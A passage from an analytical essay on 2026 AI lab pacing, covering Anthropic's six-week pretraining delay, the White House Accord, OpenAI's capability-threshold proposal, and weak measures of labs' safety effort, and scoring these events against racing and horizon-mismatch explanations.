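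Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk also backed Amodei's call. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

A lab gives up very little by agreeing in this way. A lab that is behind gains if the lab in front slows down, and the lab in front gains if everyone slows down and the ranking stays the same. The replies therefore show that the leaders thought a joint slowdown was respectable, and perhaps desirable, but not how much any of them would give up for it.

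In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Anthropic would give up much. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks that Anthropic is winning the race, that every part of the plan would benefit it, and that it could revise any part that got in its way.

Karpf also objects to the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks and regulators can impose large fines. An evaluator invited by a lab can lose access, and may hope for a far better-paid job there. Anthropic's terms for the evaluator METR, announced in October, answer part of this objection, because Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

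Factors that had little to do with forecasts also help explain the essay's timing. Murphy notes that it appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

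The Accord covers roughly the first of Amodei's three steps. It sets no limit on how fast a company may train or release models.

In October OpenAI said that pacing would require labs to act collectively and governments to change the labs' incentives. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a lab would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes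 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

OpenAI took one small step alone by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggesting that labs use it to compare their progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that shared standards are more urgent. A common measure would help labs notice sooner if a rival broke an agreement.

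### What Anthropic did alone in November

Also on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do before any law required it. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

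Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also transferring more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable. According to Parekh, dozens had already moved, and the next group included several of the most senior people on these teams. Parekh also notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

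Anthropic's six-week training delay is the best evidence in the record that horizon mismatch is fading. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and no agreement required it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the dollar example based on Gan's model, a month's delay cost a lab $55 billion, so six weeks would cost about $76 billion.

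The six-week pretraining pause probably set Anthropic back less than it seemed to. OpenAI had also lost several weeks in August and September, so Anthropic lost less ground than it would have a few months earlier. Anthropic may also have had other uses for its chips. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower.

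Some of the work also protects Anthropic itself. The delay was meant partly to improve security around its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders benefit if criminals cannot steal a dangerous model, but the weights are also among the company's most valuable property. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

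### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 days together

Amodei wants the law to make labs wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and he suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least initially. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with competitors.

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who rejected Bostrom's case for speed, considers the offer almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control, in which case six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the wait Amodei wants for everyone would gain 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September.

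Even 84 days may be an overestimate, because work on the next model can continue by other means during each wait. The Straits Times also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the speed had exactly doubled, a year with a six-week delay would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a rough calculation, which assumes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped and a rival took its place, the risk of disaster would rise from 20% to 40%. Stopping would be worthwhile only if it made the others at least 20 percentage points safer, for example by persuading governments to act.

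The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make its rivals more reckless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that it does. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits and customers value them. He tells new staff to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but replies that Anthropic also draws other labs into a faster race towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety gains do not make up for this, because even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Gan's model suggests that a careful lab can have some effect on its rivals, though much less than a common rule.

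Amodei asked for rules that would restrain competitors, but he also defended liability that applies to his own company. Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing any weakening of liability law, under which AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This is a form of the negligence rule, which Shavell found can make companies careful even when they could not pay for all the damage. However, Amodei was defending existing liability, not asking to bear more.

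### Measures of safety effort

There is no consistent record of how much labs spend on safety. Announcements are a poor substitute, and the available measures are weak.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, the closest thing to a regular scorecard. It asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. The table shows the overall grades from the first edition and the one published a year later.

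| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

Every grade rose, which may mean that labs do more as the date comes nearer. The rise may also reflect changes to the panel and the indicators between editions, and a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy or answering the institute's questions. In the 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control, the part most relevant to catastrophe. The grades also predate all the events of 2026.

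Staff numbers are easier to understand but rarely public, and they can mislead when a company is growing. If a lab expands from 300 people to 1,500 and its safety team from 30 to 90, the team has tripled while its share of the staff has fallen from 10% to 6%. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is more useful because it also took them off capabilities work, though outsiders cannot tell whether the company will hire others to replace them.

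In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, since a paper may take a week or a year. They also fall when labs keep results secret, and they have become even harder to interpret now that AI does part of the research.

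Computing power would be the best single measure because safety and product teams compete for the same chips, but labs do not regularly publish how they divide it. OpenAI's 20% was a rare public figure, and outsiders learned from former staff and anonymous sources that the team had not received it.

Even an accurate total would combine work to prevent catastrophes with work to make chatbots reliable for business customers.

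### Scoring the record

The table gives a judgment of how well each event fits the three explanations.

| Event | Horizon mismatch | Racing | Losses fall on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team (2024) | Against | For | Weakly for |
| Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause (February 2026) | Against | For | Neutral |
| OpenAI pauses training twice (August and September 2026) | Neutral | Against | For |
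| Lab leaders endorse a joint slowdown, then sign an accord that does not require one (September 2026) | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| Anthropic delays a model and moves staff to safety (November 2026) | For | Partly against | Weakly against |

Racing between labs fits more of the events than any other explanation, but it doesn't fit the delays that two labs each accepted on their own. Those delays lasted days or weeks, while the leading labs are a few months apart. Competition seems to have kept the delays short without preventing them.

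Horizon mismatch does worst at explaining what the labs did before the autumn of 2026. A defender could reply that decision horizons often end on a fixed date. An employee whose last shares vest in 2030 has a financial reason to care about harm in 2029 but none to care about harm in 2031, so effort might rise suddenly once the expected date falls within the horizon. This could explain why Anthropic acted in November, but it explains less well why the company loosened its policy in February, when Amodei's timeline was already short.

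A California law requiring large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents also took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that August. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift. A lab that expects regulation gives up less by adopting a rule early, and may hope to influence the law.

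The share listings could have encouraged the labs either to slow down or to speed up, because a company selling shares wants to look both responsible and fast. Anthropic filed draft papers for its listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. The share price had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before the announcement and was up about 8% in early trading on the day. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, but one morning's trading cannot show that they welcomed it. OpenAI put off its own listing beyond 2026, citing its safety work.

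Growth is the hardest of these factors to separate from shorter timelines. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023 and roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so its owners had more than 400 times as much to lose. That increase is far larger than the two-thirds increase in horizon weight over the same three years. Higher revenue also made safety work easier to afford. Anthropic's safety budget could therefore have risen very sharply since 2023 even if nobody had changed how far ahead they looked.

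Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic's safety and security are not good enough by January 2027. Extending the delay would be harder than committing to the first six weeks, especially if OpenAI were training at full speed and no new incident had occurred.
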